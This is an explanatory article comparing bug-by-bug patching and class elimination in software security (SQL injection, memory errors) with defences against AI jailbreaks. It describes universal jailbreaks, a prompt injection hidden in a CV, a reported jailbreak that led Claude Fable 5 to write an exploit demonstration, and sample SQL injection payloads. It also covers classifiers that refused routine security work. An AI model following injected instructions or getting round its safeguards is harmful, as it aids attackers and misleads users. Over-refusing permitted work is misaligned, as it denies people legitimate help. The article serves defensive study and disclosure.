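# Eliminating Whole Classes of Vulnerability or Fixing Bugs One by One: What Software Security Suggests for Jailbreak Defence

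## What is the difference between fixing a bug and eliminating its class?

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner forbids, such as letting outsiders read private data, take over programs or bring services down. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a patch is a change that repairs one known vulnerability or blocks one known attack. Much of the daily work of defence is patching, in which someone finds a flaw, the maker repairs it and customers install the repair. All vulnerabilities with the same root cause form a vulnerability class. Defenders can sometimes eliminate a class by changing a programming language, an interface or a whole system so that no new vulnerability of that class can arise where the change applies.

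The companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar choice. Their models decline some requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons, and people keep finding ways around the refusals. Developers can block each workaround as it appears, but it is harder to know whether they could also prevent whole kinds of workaround. Software security is the obvious place to look for guidance, because defenders there have tried both approaches for decades.

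Public security records already distinguish individual flaws from classes of flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each flaw in a specific product its own label, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) labels the classes, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The alert concerns SQL injection, which is class CWE-89.

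### A worked example: SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs put questions to databases. When someone logs in to a website, a program on the server typically writes an SQL query around whatever the visitor typed and sends it to the database. Halfond, Viegas and Orso, in *A Classification of SQL Injection Attacks and Countermeasures*, use a login page with three fields:

```
query = "SELECT accounts FROM users WHERE login='" + login +
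        "' AND pass='" + password + "' AND pin=" + pin
```

The plus signs join pieces of text end to end. If a visitor enters *doe*, *secret* and *123*, the database receives this:

```
SELECT accounts FROM users WHERE login='doe' AND pass='secret' AND pin=123
```

It looks for a row in which all three values match. If it finds one, the page shows the account; if not, the page reports a failed login.

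Now suppose a visitor types `' or 1=1 -- ` into the login field and leaves the others empty:

```
SELECT accounts FROM users WHERE login='' or 1=1 -- ' AND pass='' AND pin=
```

The first quotation mark in the input closes the login name early, so the database reads what follows as part of the command. The condition `1=1` holds for every row, and the two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, which removes the password check. The database therefore returns every account, and the page treats any non-empty result as a successful login. The attack works because the web program treats the query as a plain string of characters, while the database treats it as a structured command. Su and Wassermann describe this mismatch in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*.

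The obvious patch is a filter that doubles every quotation mark in the input, since SQL reads a doubled mark inside text as a literal quotation mark. The database then searches for a user named `' or 1=1 -- `, finds nobody, and the attack fails.

But the PIN is a number, and the query puts no quotation marks around it. A visitor who types `0 OR 1=1` there has used no character that the filter looks for:

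```
SELECT accounts FROM users WHERE login='x' AND pass='x' AND pin=0 OR 1=1
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the whole condition is true again and the query returns every account. Su and Wassermann show this vulnerability in an online shop's page that doubled quotation marks correctly but still exposed every stored card number through a numeric field.

A developer can patch that too, by accepting only digits in the PIN field. Halfond and colleagues describe an attack that may follow, in which someone registers under a user name containing a quotation mark and a comment sign. The site escapes the name properly when saving it, so the database stores the original text. Later, the page for changing passwords inserts the stored name, unescaped, into a new command, which resets the administrator's password. The escaping at registration worked, but it did not protect the later command.

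Stricter filters can cause false positives, which are harmless inputs that a safeguard blocks. Su and Wassermann point out that a site that forbids quotation marks may turn away a customer called O'Brian, and the ban would still leave the PIN field open. *CWE-89*, the entry for the class in MITRE's CWE catalogue, includes unquoted fields among the standard ways past such lists of forbidden characters. CISA and the FBI call input filtering brittle and hard to enforce at scale.

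The parameterised query takes another route. The programmer writes the command with placeholders where the values will go:

```
SELECT accounts FROM users WHERE login=? AND pass=? AND pin=?
```

The database receives this text first and works out its structure: one table and three comparisons, all of which must hold. The program then sends what the visitor typed, and the database puts each item into its slot as a value. If the login is `' or 1=1 -- `, the database compares that whole string with the stored names. The PIN `0 OR 1=1` may produce an error or a failed match, but it cannot add a condition, because the conditions were fixed before the input arrived. Mr O'Brian can log in despite the apostrophe in his name. Nothing examines the input for signs of an attack. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit body for web security, recommends this method and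 strongly discourages escaping input.

The method is limited because placeholders can stand only for values. If a program lets visitors choose a table, column or sort order, OWASP advises matching the choice against a fixed list in the program's own code. MITRE also warns that programmers can reintroduce the flaw by concatenating strings inside the safer constructs.

A larger difficulty is that developers have to use the fix. The MySQL database has offered prepared statements, the feature behind parameterised queries, since 2004, but SQL injection flaws still occur two decades later. Between 31 May and 15 June 2023 Progress, the maker of a file-transfer product, had to patch three critical ones while criminals were exploiting them. According to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024), the security firm Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected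 organisations and almost 95 million affected people. SQL injection ranks second, up from third a year earlier, in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which draws on 39,080 CVE records. However, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that websites now rarely have the flaw. His account and MITRE's ranking may differ partly because CVE records mostly concern products that many customers install, and a flaw in one company's own website seldom gets a record.

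### Three levels of response

The SQL example contains three kinds of response, and they differ in what remains afterwards.

At the lowest level, defenders patch bugs one at a time. The doubled quotation marks and the digits-only rule each closed one way in, and the next way in needed its own fix. The patching never ends, and customers are exposed from the moment an attacker learns of a flaw until they install the fix.

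One level up, defenders mitigate the class, leaving the flaw in place but making it harder to exploit or limiting the damage it can do. For example, an application firewall inspects traffic to a website and blocks whatever resembles an attack. MITRE rates its effectiveness against SQL injection as moderate, because attackers may disguise the input or reach the program by a route the firewall does not cover, and the firewall may also reject legitimate requests. Another mitigation is to give each program only the rights it needs. If the login page's database account can only read the user table, an injected command to delete that table fails even though the injection itself worked.

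At the highest level of defence, defenders eliminate the whole class of bug. For example, a program that uses placeholders in all its SQL queries has no SQL injection flaws.

Google (2024) describes a similar progression for memory errors, flaws in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. In its account, the industry first patched these errors, then made them harder to exploit, then searched for them automatically, and finally began preventing them at the source, chiefly through memory-safe languages, in which programmers ordinarily cannot make them. Google is describing its own strategy, so it has an interest in presenting prevention as the final stage. The third stage, automated search, belongs with patching in the scheme above, because each bug found still needs its own repair.

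### A test for class elimination

Vendors like to announce that they have dealt with a whole category of attack, so it helps to have a way of checking. The following test is this reference's own. A defence eliminates a class if the answer to all three questions is yes:

1. Can someone define the forbidden behaviour exactly?
2. Does something that the attacker's input cannot influence enforce the rule?
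3. Does the rule cover code or inputs that nobody has written yet?

For SQL injection the answer to question 1 is yes, and Su and Wassermann supplied the definition. It uses the parse tree, a diagram of how the parts of a command nest inside one another. A query that a program assembles from its own fixed text and a user's input is an attack if it is valid SQL and, for some piece of input, no single node of a permitted type has exactly that input beneath it. In the honest login, *123* sits under one node, the node for a number. In the attack, the *0* belongs to the comparison `pin=0` and the rest of the input attaches higher up, so no node contains the input by itself. A computer can check this mechanically. Su and Wassermann built a checker that applies the definition, and in their own tests, which drew partly on attack lists from an independent research group, it missed no attacks, flagged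 no legitimate queries and took about three milliseconds per query.

The exact definition of injection is also narrow. It does not count a programmer's own command that deletes the wrong table as an attack. It also excludes a case OWASP mentions, in which a visitor replaces one legal value with another, such as someone else's customer number, and the program returns that customer's record. The query's structure has not changed, so this is not injection, and parameterised queries do not prevent it.

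The answer to question 2 is also clearly yes, because the database sets the structure of the query before the input reaches it, and no input can change that structure. On question 3, placeholders cover every future input, including attacks that nobody has thought of, but they protect future code only if programmers use them. This is why CISA and the FBI want manufacturers to supply libraries that make the safe method the default and to check for it whenever a programmer submits new code.

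The quotation-mark filter does worse. It fails question 1 because its rule concerns a character, which is only a rough sign of the behaviour that anyone wants to forbid. It passes question 2 because no input can rewrite the filter, but it fails question 3 because injection through a numeric field needs no quotation mark. The account with minimal rights passes all three questions for a different rule, "this account deletes nothing", while the injection flaw stays in place. The test therefore always needs a named behaviour, and a defence may eliminate a kind of harm without eliminating the kind of flaw that leads to it.

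### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the two main safeguards

A jailbreak is an input or strategy that gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards should block. Most jailbreaks matter little by themselves. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines as prompting approaches that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draw out detailed, specific harmful information. The paper considers a novice who wants to carry out a dangerous scientific process. The novice cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, needs help at many separate steps, and needs more detail than a general overview gives. A jailbreak that works only occasionally on one question would leave this person stuck. MITRE records a software attack comparable to a universal jailbreak, in which a single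 SQL injection string compromised a large number of web servers in 2008. That string worked across many different programs, much as a universal jailbreak works across many questions.

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to follow instructions in text it should only process as data. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. David C argues that the resemblance to the login page is misleading. A database distinguishes commands from values, and placeholders enforce that distinction. A language model receives its developer's instructions and the stranger's document as one stream of text, and only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word. He concludes that, for current models, prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

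In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in a prompt injection it is a third party who wrote a document the model reads, and the victim is often the user. Users are entitled to give the model instructions, and the developer wants to forbid certain content in the answers. Jailbreaks would therefore remain possible even if the model perfectly separated instructions from data.

Refusal training is the older of the two main safeguards. Developers show a model many harmful requests and adjust its internal parameters until it tends to decline them, and they include harmless requests so that it does not learn to decline everything. The same network reads the attacker's text and decides whether to refuse, with no separate component involved. In an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a Claude model without further protection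 refused 14% of jailbreak attempts on chemical-weapons topics. Because the test used only jailbreak attempts, the figure is a poor guide to how often the model declines when someone simply asks.

A classifier flags or blocks harmful exchanges. It is either a separate model or a detector that reads the main model's internal activity. Sharma and colleagues use two. One reads the user's input. The other reads the answer, estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and cuts it off once the estimate passes a threshold. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They had a model generate examples of each kind, then translated, paraphrased and disguised the examples with known jailbreak techniques. With classifiers in place, the refusal rate on the same kind of test rose above 95%, and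 the share of ordinary traffic refused rose by 0.38 percentage points. These are the company's measurements of its own product. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presents a newer design in which the classifier judges each answer together with the conversation around it, because attackers had exploited a classifier that saw the answer alone.

The constitution is much less precise than a parse tree. It permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids scaling up the production of restricted chemicals, but chemists would disagree about some requests in between. A classifier is separate from the model it guards, but it has to interpret the attacker's text to judge it, which a database using placeholders never does. Training can expose either safeguard to many attacks, though never to all the ones people will invent, and researchers do not even agree on how to sort jailbreaks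 into classes.

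## What does fixing flaws one at a time achieve, in software and for jailbreaks?

Each repair leaves attackers with one fewer flaw to exploit. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, continued patching should eventually make them scarce. Security researchers have argued for two decades over whether this happens. The answer matters to AI developers because blocking jailbreaks one at a time makes most sense if jailbreaks eventually run out, or if developers can block each one before it does much harm.

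### Does patching use up the supply of bugs?

Publishing a repair does some harm as well as good, because the announcement tells every attacker about the flaw while many users have yet to install the patch. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, weighed the harm against the benefit. Suppose a well-meaning researcher is the first person to find a flaw. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a patch, and society bears the cost of the break-ins that follow (C_public). If she keeps quiet, nothing happens unless somebody else finds the flaw. In the worst case that person is a criminal, who exploits it in secret for a while (C_private) until the flaw becomes public and the usual break-ins follow. If p is the probability that somebody finds the flaw again, reporting it lowers the expected cost only when

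```
p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public
```

If secret exploitation does a quarter as much damage as the public phase, for example, p has to exceed 80%.

The value of p depends on how many flaws the program contains. The more there are, the less likely two people searching the program are to find the same one, and the smaller the share of flaws each patch removes. If there are thousands, two people will rarely find the same flaw, and a patch hardly changes the total. Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, but the rate of discovery should fall as they run out, so it gives a rough idea of how many are left.

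Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to look for that fall in the discovery rate. He followed four software releases: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None showed a decline that he considered reliable. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, and among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline. When he pooled all the flaws, he got the estimate most favourable to patching, that half are found within about two and a half years. That estimate was too optimistic, because programs released late in the period had not been out long enough for anyone to find the flaws that take years to surface.

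Rescorla also considered what would happen if the favourable estimate were right and every flaw eventually surfaced. Leaving flaws unreported would then only postpone the break-ins, but economists give future costs less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the postponed cost is 89% of the original, and at 12% it is 66%. At the lower rate, reporting would be worthwhile only if discovery by criminals cost at least 12% more than discovery by well-meaning researchers. At the higher rate, it would have to cost about 52% more. He doubted that it did, because heavy exploitation soon reveals a flaw.

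His evidence is weaker than his conclusion suggests. His samples of 39 to 111 flaws were small and noisy, so the tests could easily miss a slow decline, and he had no measure of how hard people were searching. He acknowledged both problems and did not call bug-hunting useless. He also limited his argument to new examples of known vulnerability classes, and thought that research into new classes and into defences might well be worthwhile. For routine bugs, he recommended putting more effort into getting patches installed quickly, which would reduce C_public.

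Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found signs that vulnerabilities were being depleted in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. He later added a note that in a larger data set, studied in Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine*, the decline started later and was slower than he had predicted. *Milk or Wine* used OpenBSD partly because it was a favourable case. If even OpenBSD showed no decline, less careful projects presumably would not either.

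ICAT did not reliably record when a flaw had first appeared, so Ozment and Schechter checked the old source code by hand. They covered fifteen versions and seven and a half years, from May 1998 to November 2005. Of the 140 flaws reported in that time, 87 were already present in the first version. People reported 58 of these older flaws in the first half of the study period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that the rate fell from about one report every 20 days to one every 42. They also estimated that people had found about 68% of the original version's flaws by the end, which would leave nearly a third undiscovered after more than seven years of attention from an unusually careful team. Half of the older flaws that were reported took at least 2.6 years to find.

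The other 53 flaws came from code that the developers added or changed during the study. Version 2.4, for instance, added or changed about 420,000 lines, including new encryption software, and people later found 14 flaws that dated from it. Patching reduced the number of flaws in the old code, while new code introduced more.

The OpenBSD study has one of the same limitations as Rescorla's. Vulnerability reports do not record how many people were searching or for how long, so reports may have fallen partly because people lost interest. The study also counted some bundled repairs as a single flaw, which it acknowledges may make the decline look steeper. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of the Firefox browser. It concluded that both had become less vulnerable with age, but that today's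 developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier developers did.

The history of OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relies on, shows that how much bug-fixing achieves depends heavily on effort. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that let outsiders read the memory of web servers. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016 the monthly number of code changes had tripled, and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. OpenSSL had looked safer before Heartbleed only because few people were looking for flaws.

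Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, therefore measured how long each flaw stayed in the code before somebody fixed it, which is less sensitive to effort. They built an automatic method for estimating this, checked it against 1,171 flaws whose origin people had already traced, and applied it to 5,914 flaws in eleven open-source projects. Flaws lasted about four years on average, with project averages ranging from about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's browser, to about seven in OpenSSL.

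The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which a flaw's age doesn't affect its chance of being found. A flaw hidden for five years is as likely to be found in the next year as a new one. With an average lifetime of four years, about 22% of the remaining flaws are found each year, and about 8% are still there after ten years. These figures cover only flaws that somebody eventually found. They suggest that code slowly gets safer if nothing new is added to it, and Google reports the same for older memory errors in Android.

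Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of flaws when they were fixed had been rising, largely because the projects were getting older. Vulnerable code still did not last as long as other code, and in some projects the gap was widening, which the researchers saw as a possible sign of maturity.

The researchers also checked whether fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, had helped. They found that the introduction of fuzzers did not significantly shorten the lives of memory-related flaws, but said the question needs more work.

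AI models are a newer way to search for flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the company's Claude Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model and than all but the most skilled people. This is a developer's claim about its own product, which it has released only to selected partners. If it is right, defenders could remove flaws from old code much faster than the OpenBSD team did. Rescorla's calculation would also change, because people who search the same code with similar models will tend to find the same flaws. That would raise p and make it riskier to leave a flaw unreported.

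### Attackers return to flaws that vendors have already patched

The depletion studies count each flaw as gone once the vendor has patched it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has tested that assumption on zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has a patch ready. The team checks whether each zero-day resembles a flaw that was already known.

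| Period | Exploited zero-days detected | Variants of earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The 2020 figures come from Stone (2021), *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, and the underlying counts are in WeLiveSecurity (2021). The half-year count comes from Stone (2022), and the full-year count comes from Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*.

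Stone said that for some of these variants, attackers needed to change only a line or two of code to have a working exploit again. An Internet Explorer flaw that attackers used in 2020 was a variant of three earlier flaws, all of which criminals had already exploited. SecurityWeek's *Half of 2022's Zero-Days Are Variants of Previous Vulnerabilities* (2022) quotes Stone as saying that four of the zero-days from early 2022 were variants of ones used in 2021. The vendors had patched the earlier exploit but left enough of the cause in place for attackers to return within about a year. The online shop had the same problem when its quotation-mark filter left the numeric field open.

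Later code changes can also undo a correct fix. In another post, Stone (2022) traced a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that developers fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016. Attackers were exploiting it in 2022.

Other fixes are slow to reach users. Beer (2022) described flaws in the software for Mali graphics chips, which many Android phones use. The vendor had fixed them, but the fixes had not yet reached phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and others, so attackers could still exploit the flaws.

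The Project Zero numbers cover only the attacks that somebody detected, and the counts are small. They also describe what attackers used, not how often patches fail, since vendors issue far more patches than attackers try to get around. A high share of variants might even be a good sign. Beer writes that attackers take the path of least resistance, so they may be going back to old flaws because new ones have become harder to find. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports that the number of detected zero-days fell from 69 in 2021 to 41 in 2022, but calls the picture more complicated than a clear win. Still, Stone judged that more comprehensive patching could have prevented at least half of the zero-days from early 2022. A vendor gets more from each report by repairing the root cause than by blocking only the exploit it has seen.

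### Blocking a jailbreak after seeing one example

AI developers who learn of a jailbreak can likewise block that one prompt or try to block all similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of the second approach in *Rapid Response*. The team, which included several Anthropic researchers, noted that no defence had yet made a model immune to jailbreaks, so they proposed that developers watch for new ones and adapt quickly, as software vendors do with patches.

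In their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, the researchers ran six published jailbreak strategies against three language models, each behind a classifier that checked the user's input. They gave the defence one successful example of each strategy, and more in later trials. Another language model then wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy that kept the example's style but asked for different harmful things. The defence adapted to these imitations and to a set of harmless requests. Finally, the researchers attacked again with new attempts using the same strategies, and with altered versions that the defence had never seen.

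They compared five ways of adapting. One had a language model write text patterns that matched the attacks, another retrained the input classifier, and a third trained a simple statistical filter on numerical summaries of the prompts. The other two left every model unchanged. One of these showed the classifier similar known attacks each time it judged a request, and the other added a protective passage to the user's prompt.

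Retraining the classifier worked best. After one example of each strategy, attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions less than 1/15 as often. The text patterns made the original strategies succeed less than 1/15 as often, but they lost much more of their effect when the attacks changed. The retrained classifier had apparently learned something more general. Generating more imitations helped it a great deal.

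Retraining had little effect on ordinary users, as the classifier rejected only slightly more real ChatGPT requests than before. The researchers note that this may be partly because the retraining data included requests from the same collection, which the classifier had probably never seen in its original training.

A patient attacker may still succeed after a 15-fold reduction. If an altered attack worked half the time before the repair, it now works about 3.3% of the time, and someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success. After a 240-fold reduction, that chance is about 19%. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and a developer can suspend an account that keeps triggering the classifier.

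The benchmark is also an easier test for the defence than a real attacker would be. The researchers chose the altered versions without looking at how the new classifier behaved. A real attacker can probe the repaired system, see what it blocks and adjust until something gets through. The 15-fold figure therefore describes only the first round after a repair, because the benchmark did not include a second.

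Peng and colleagues acknowledge that other defences have fared badly. They cite a leading method for training models to resist jailbreaks, which the public broke within hours of its release, and a decade of work on image-recognition systems, in which new defences often fell to existing attacks after some tuning. Their proposal accepts that attackers will get through and relies on the developer to respond each time. Whether that is good enough depends on how quickly the developer notices, how long the repair takes and how much harm a single successful attack does. An attacker who needs only one answer succeeds as soon as one attempt works, while one who needs help over many weeks may lose access partway through.

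The developer also has to notice the jailbreak. The benchmark assumes that a later review can recognise harmful answers even when nothing could stop them at the time. If the review misses a jailbreak, the developer has no example to learn from and the attacker can keep using it, as with a zero-day in software.

The number of possible jailbreaks is hard to estimate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using publicly available techniques. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. With that many jailbreaks, blocking individual prompts would probably take a very long time. However, a hundred prompts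 may work for only two or three underlying reasons, and a few targeted repairs could then deal with most of them. Ozment and Schechter faced a milder version of this problem when deciding whether several related reports counted as one flaw or several.

Another reason the OpenBSD result may not carry over to language models is that it depended on old code staying in place. In the last version, 61% of the lines had not changed in seven and a half years. AI developers replace their models far more often, and a new model may have weaknesses that the old one lacked. But they can keep the jailbreaks they have collected and train the next classifier on them, so some of the benefit of earlier fixes should remain.

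### The suspension and repair of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, one of the most capable AI models went offline for everyone because of a single reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 came with strong safeguards for general use. Its classifiers block many requests about finding or exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that are probably harmless.

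Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When the US government learnt of their report, it placed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after the release. Tom's Hardware reported that the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to AI.

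Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour it described. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable.

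Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak was minor. When it tested other models on the material in Amazon's report, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart and had led only to routine defensive work that the safeguards block as a precaution. It added that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

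If the eight-model result is right, it weakens the case for suspending Fable 5, because a criminal could have got the same help elsewhere. It also gives some support to the idea that AI makes rediscovery more likely, but only to a limited extent. Anthropic was checking whether other models could reproduce known findings, which is easier than finding a flaw without knowing that one is there.

Anthropic was grading a jailbreak of its own product, though, so it had a strong incentive to call the jailbreak minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. But Anthropic did name the models it compared, so outsiders with access to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

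Other critics complained that the safeguards blocked too much. The email company Paubox reports that some security professionals objected to Fable 5 refusing routine defensive work, which criminals also need help with for a different purpose. The repair made this worse. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and promised to refine it. It gave no figure for the increase, so customers cannot tell how much usefulness they lost in exchange for the 99%.

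The new classifier fails the test for class elimination, so it is a patch, though a fairly broad one. Anthropic aimed it at a kind of behaviour, so it should catch more than one exact prompt. But it still relies on a trained model to classify requests by what they look like, and the published figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic did not say how the classifier performs when somebody alters that technique, and the defences in RapidResponseBench lost much of their advantage against altered attacks. Its false positives are like those of an input filter that rejects the name O'Brian because of the apostrophe. A good software patch usually causes the customer no trouble once installed, whereas a classifier that blocks more attacks will often block more honest requests too.

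The company does have one advantage over most software vendors, because Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. A new classifier protects every user as soon as they switch it on, whereas some Android phones went on running the faulty Mali software after the vendor had fixed it. In Rescorla's terms, C_public almost disappears for that model if the developer makes the repair before anyone publishes the jailbreak, and the case for reporting becomes much stronger. The repair does not help users of other companies' models if the same jailbreak works there, or people who run a model on their own machines.

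Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to work with its partners to find and fix the serious ones before criminals can use them. When Fable 5 returned, nobody had yet reported a universal jailbreak for it.

### How researchers report jailbreaks

A developer can fix only the flaws it knows about, and outside researchers often have trouble reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both run bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before submitting anything, and the company grades the submission against criteria the researcher cannot see. OpenAI's terms state that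 "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed without its consent.

Publishing a working jailbreak for weapons advice before it is fixed is dangerous, so the secrecy has a purpose. But software researchers have traditionally agreed to keep a flaw secret for a few months while the vendor prepares a patch, and then published it. An indefinite ban removes the pressure to fix the problem. It may also stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness, because the agreements do not clearly permit it.

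Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent the company evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that some companies fear a record of known dangers could help someone sue them later. This is a guess about motives, and overworked safety teams could behave in much the same way.

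Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Its products have buttons for flagging a bad answer, but users can't use them to describe the method that produced it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The results from RapidResponseBench support this for the first repair, but they provide no evidence of how long a repair lasts against someone who keeps adapting, so Google may be right about the underlying weakness. Even then, a company would benefit from hearing about jailbreaks early, because it could block the ones in circulation while the slower work continues.

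After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a website where companies receive vulnerability reports. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without an NDA, publish at a time agreed with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the channel but note that Anthropic has no equally open one for jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons, which could do at least as much harm. They attribute the difference to government pressure over Fable 5. Both work with outside testers who would benefit from better terms, but the terms they criticise are the companies' own and can be checked.

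Grading is the other main complaint. Because each company applies its own criteria, a jailbreak that one treats as an emergency may count for little at another. Anthropic has been drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
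- How much skill and how many attempts does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can somebody else get hold of it?

The Amazon technique would score low on this scale's first question, given the eight-model comparison. The partners have since published a version of the scale for cyber jailbreaks. A shared scale would make grades comparable, but a developer that grades its own failures would still have an incentive to rate them as minor.

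Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to receive reports all year round, grade them, warn every affected company at the same time and allow publication after a limited delay. The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for software since 1988, passing reports to vendors and arranging a date for disclosure. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports about AI systems into the same process, but it depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

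The proposed body would also publish how many jailbreaks people find in each model, how serious they are and how long they take to fix. Ozment and Schechter could measure the depletion of flaws in OpenBSD because its developers kept a public record of every change and listed the flaws they fixed. Until AI companies release comparable records, outsiders cannot tell whether years of blocking jailbreaks one by one have made new ones harder to find.

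## What happened when a class of software bug was made impossible to write?

Seven years of patching removed about two thirds of the flaws in OpenBSD's original code, while new code introduced others. From about 2019, Google moved new development on Android, its phone operating system, towards languages that ordinarily prevent memory errors, and left most of the old code alone. Another group at Google had already begun doing something similar for flaws in websites. Both efforts have run long enough to show how well eliminating a class of bug works, what its drawbacks are and which flaws remain.

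### How a memory-safe language works

A running program keeps its data in memory, which works like a long row of numbered cells. C and C++, the languages of most of Android's older low-level code, leave it to the programmer to make sure that the program touches only the cells it should. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes past the end of the space it set aside. Suppose a login program reserves eight cells for a name, and the ninth cell records whether the user is an administrator:

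```
cells 1-8:  name
cell 9:     is_admin
```

If the program copies in a nine-character name without checking its length, the last character lands in cell 9, and the visitor may become an administrator. Other overflows let attackers run their own code.

A use-after-free happens when a program releases memory but later uses the old address. If the system has since given that memory to another part of the program, the program reads or changes whatever is now there, which an attacker may have supplied.

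Advice to be careful does not work well against either error. Kern's *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) describes a developer who notices that a large C++ program never releases certain objects, which wastes memory. She adds a line that releases them. Another part of the program, which she did not write or open and may not know about, later uses those objects, so her change has introduced a use-after-free.

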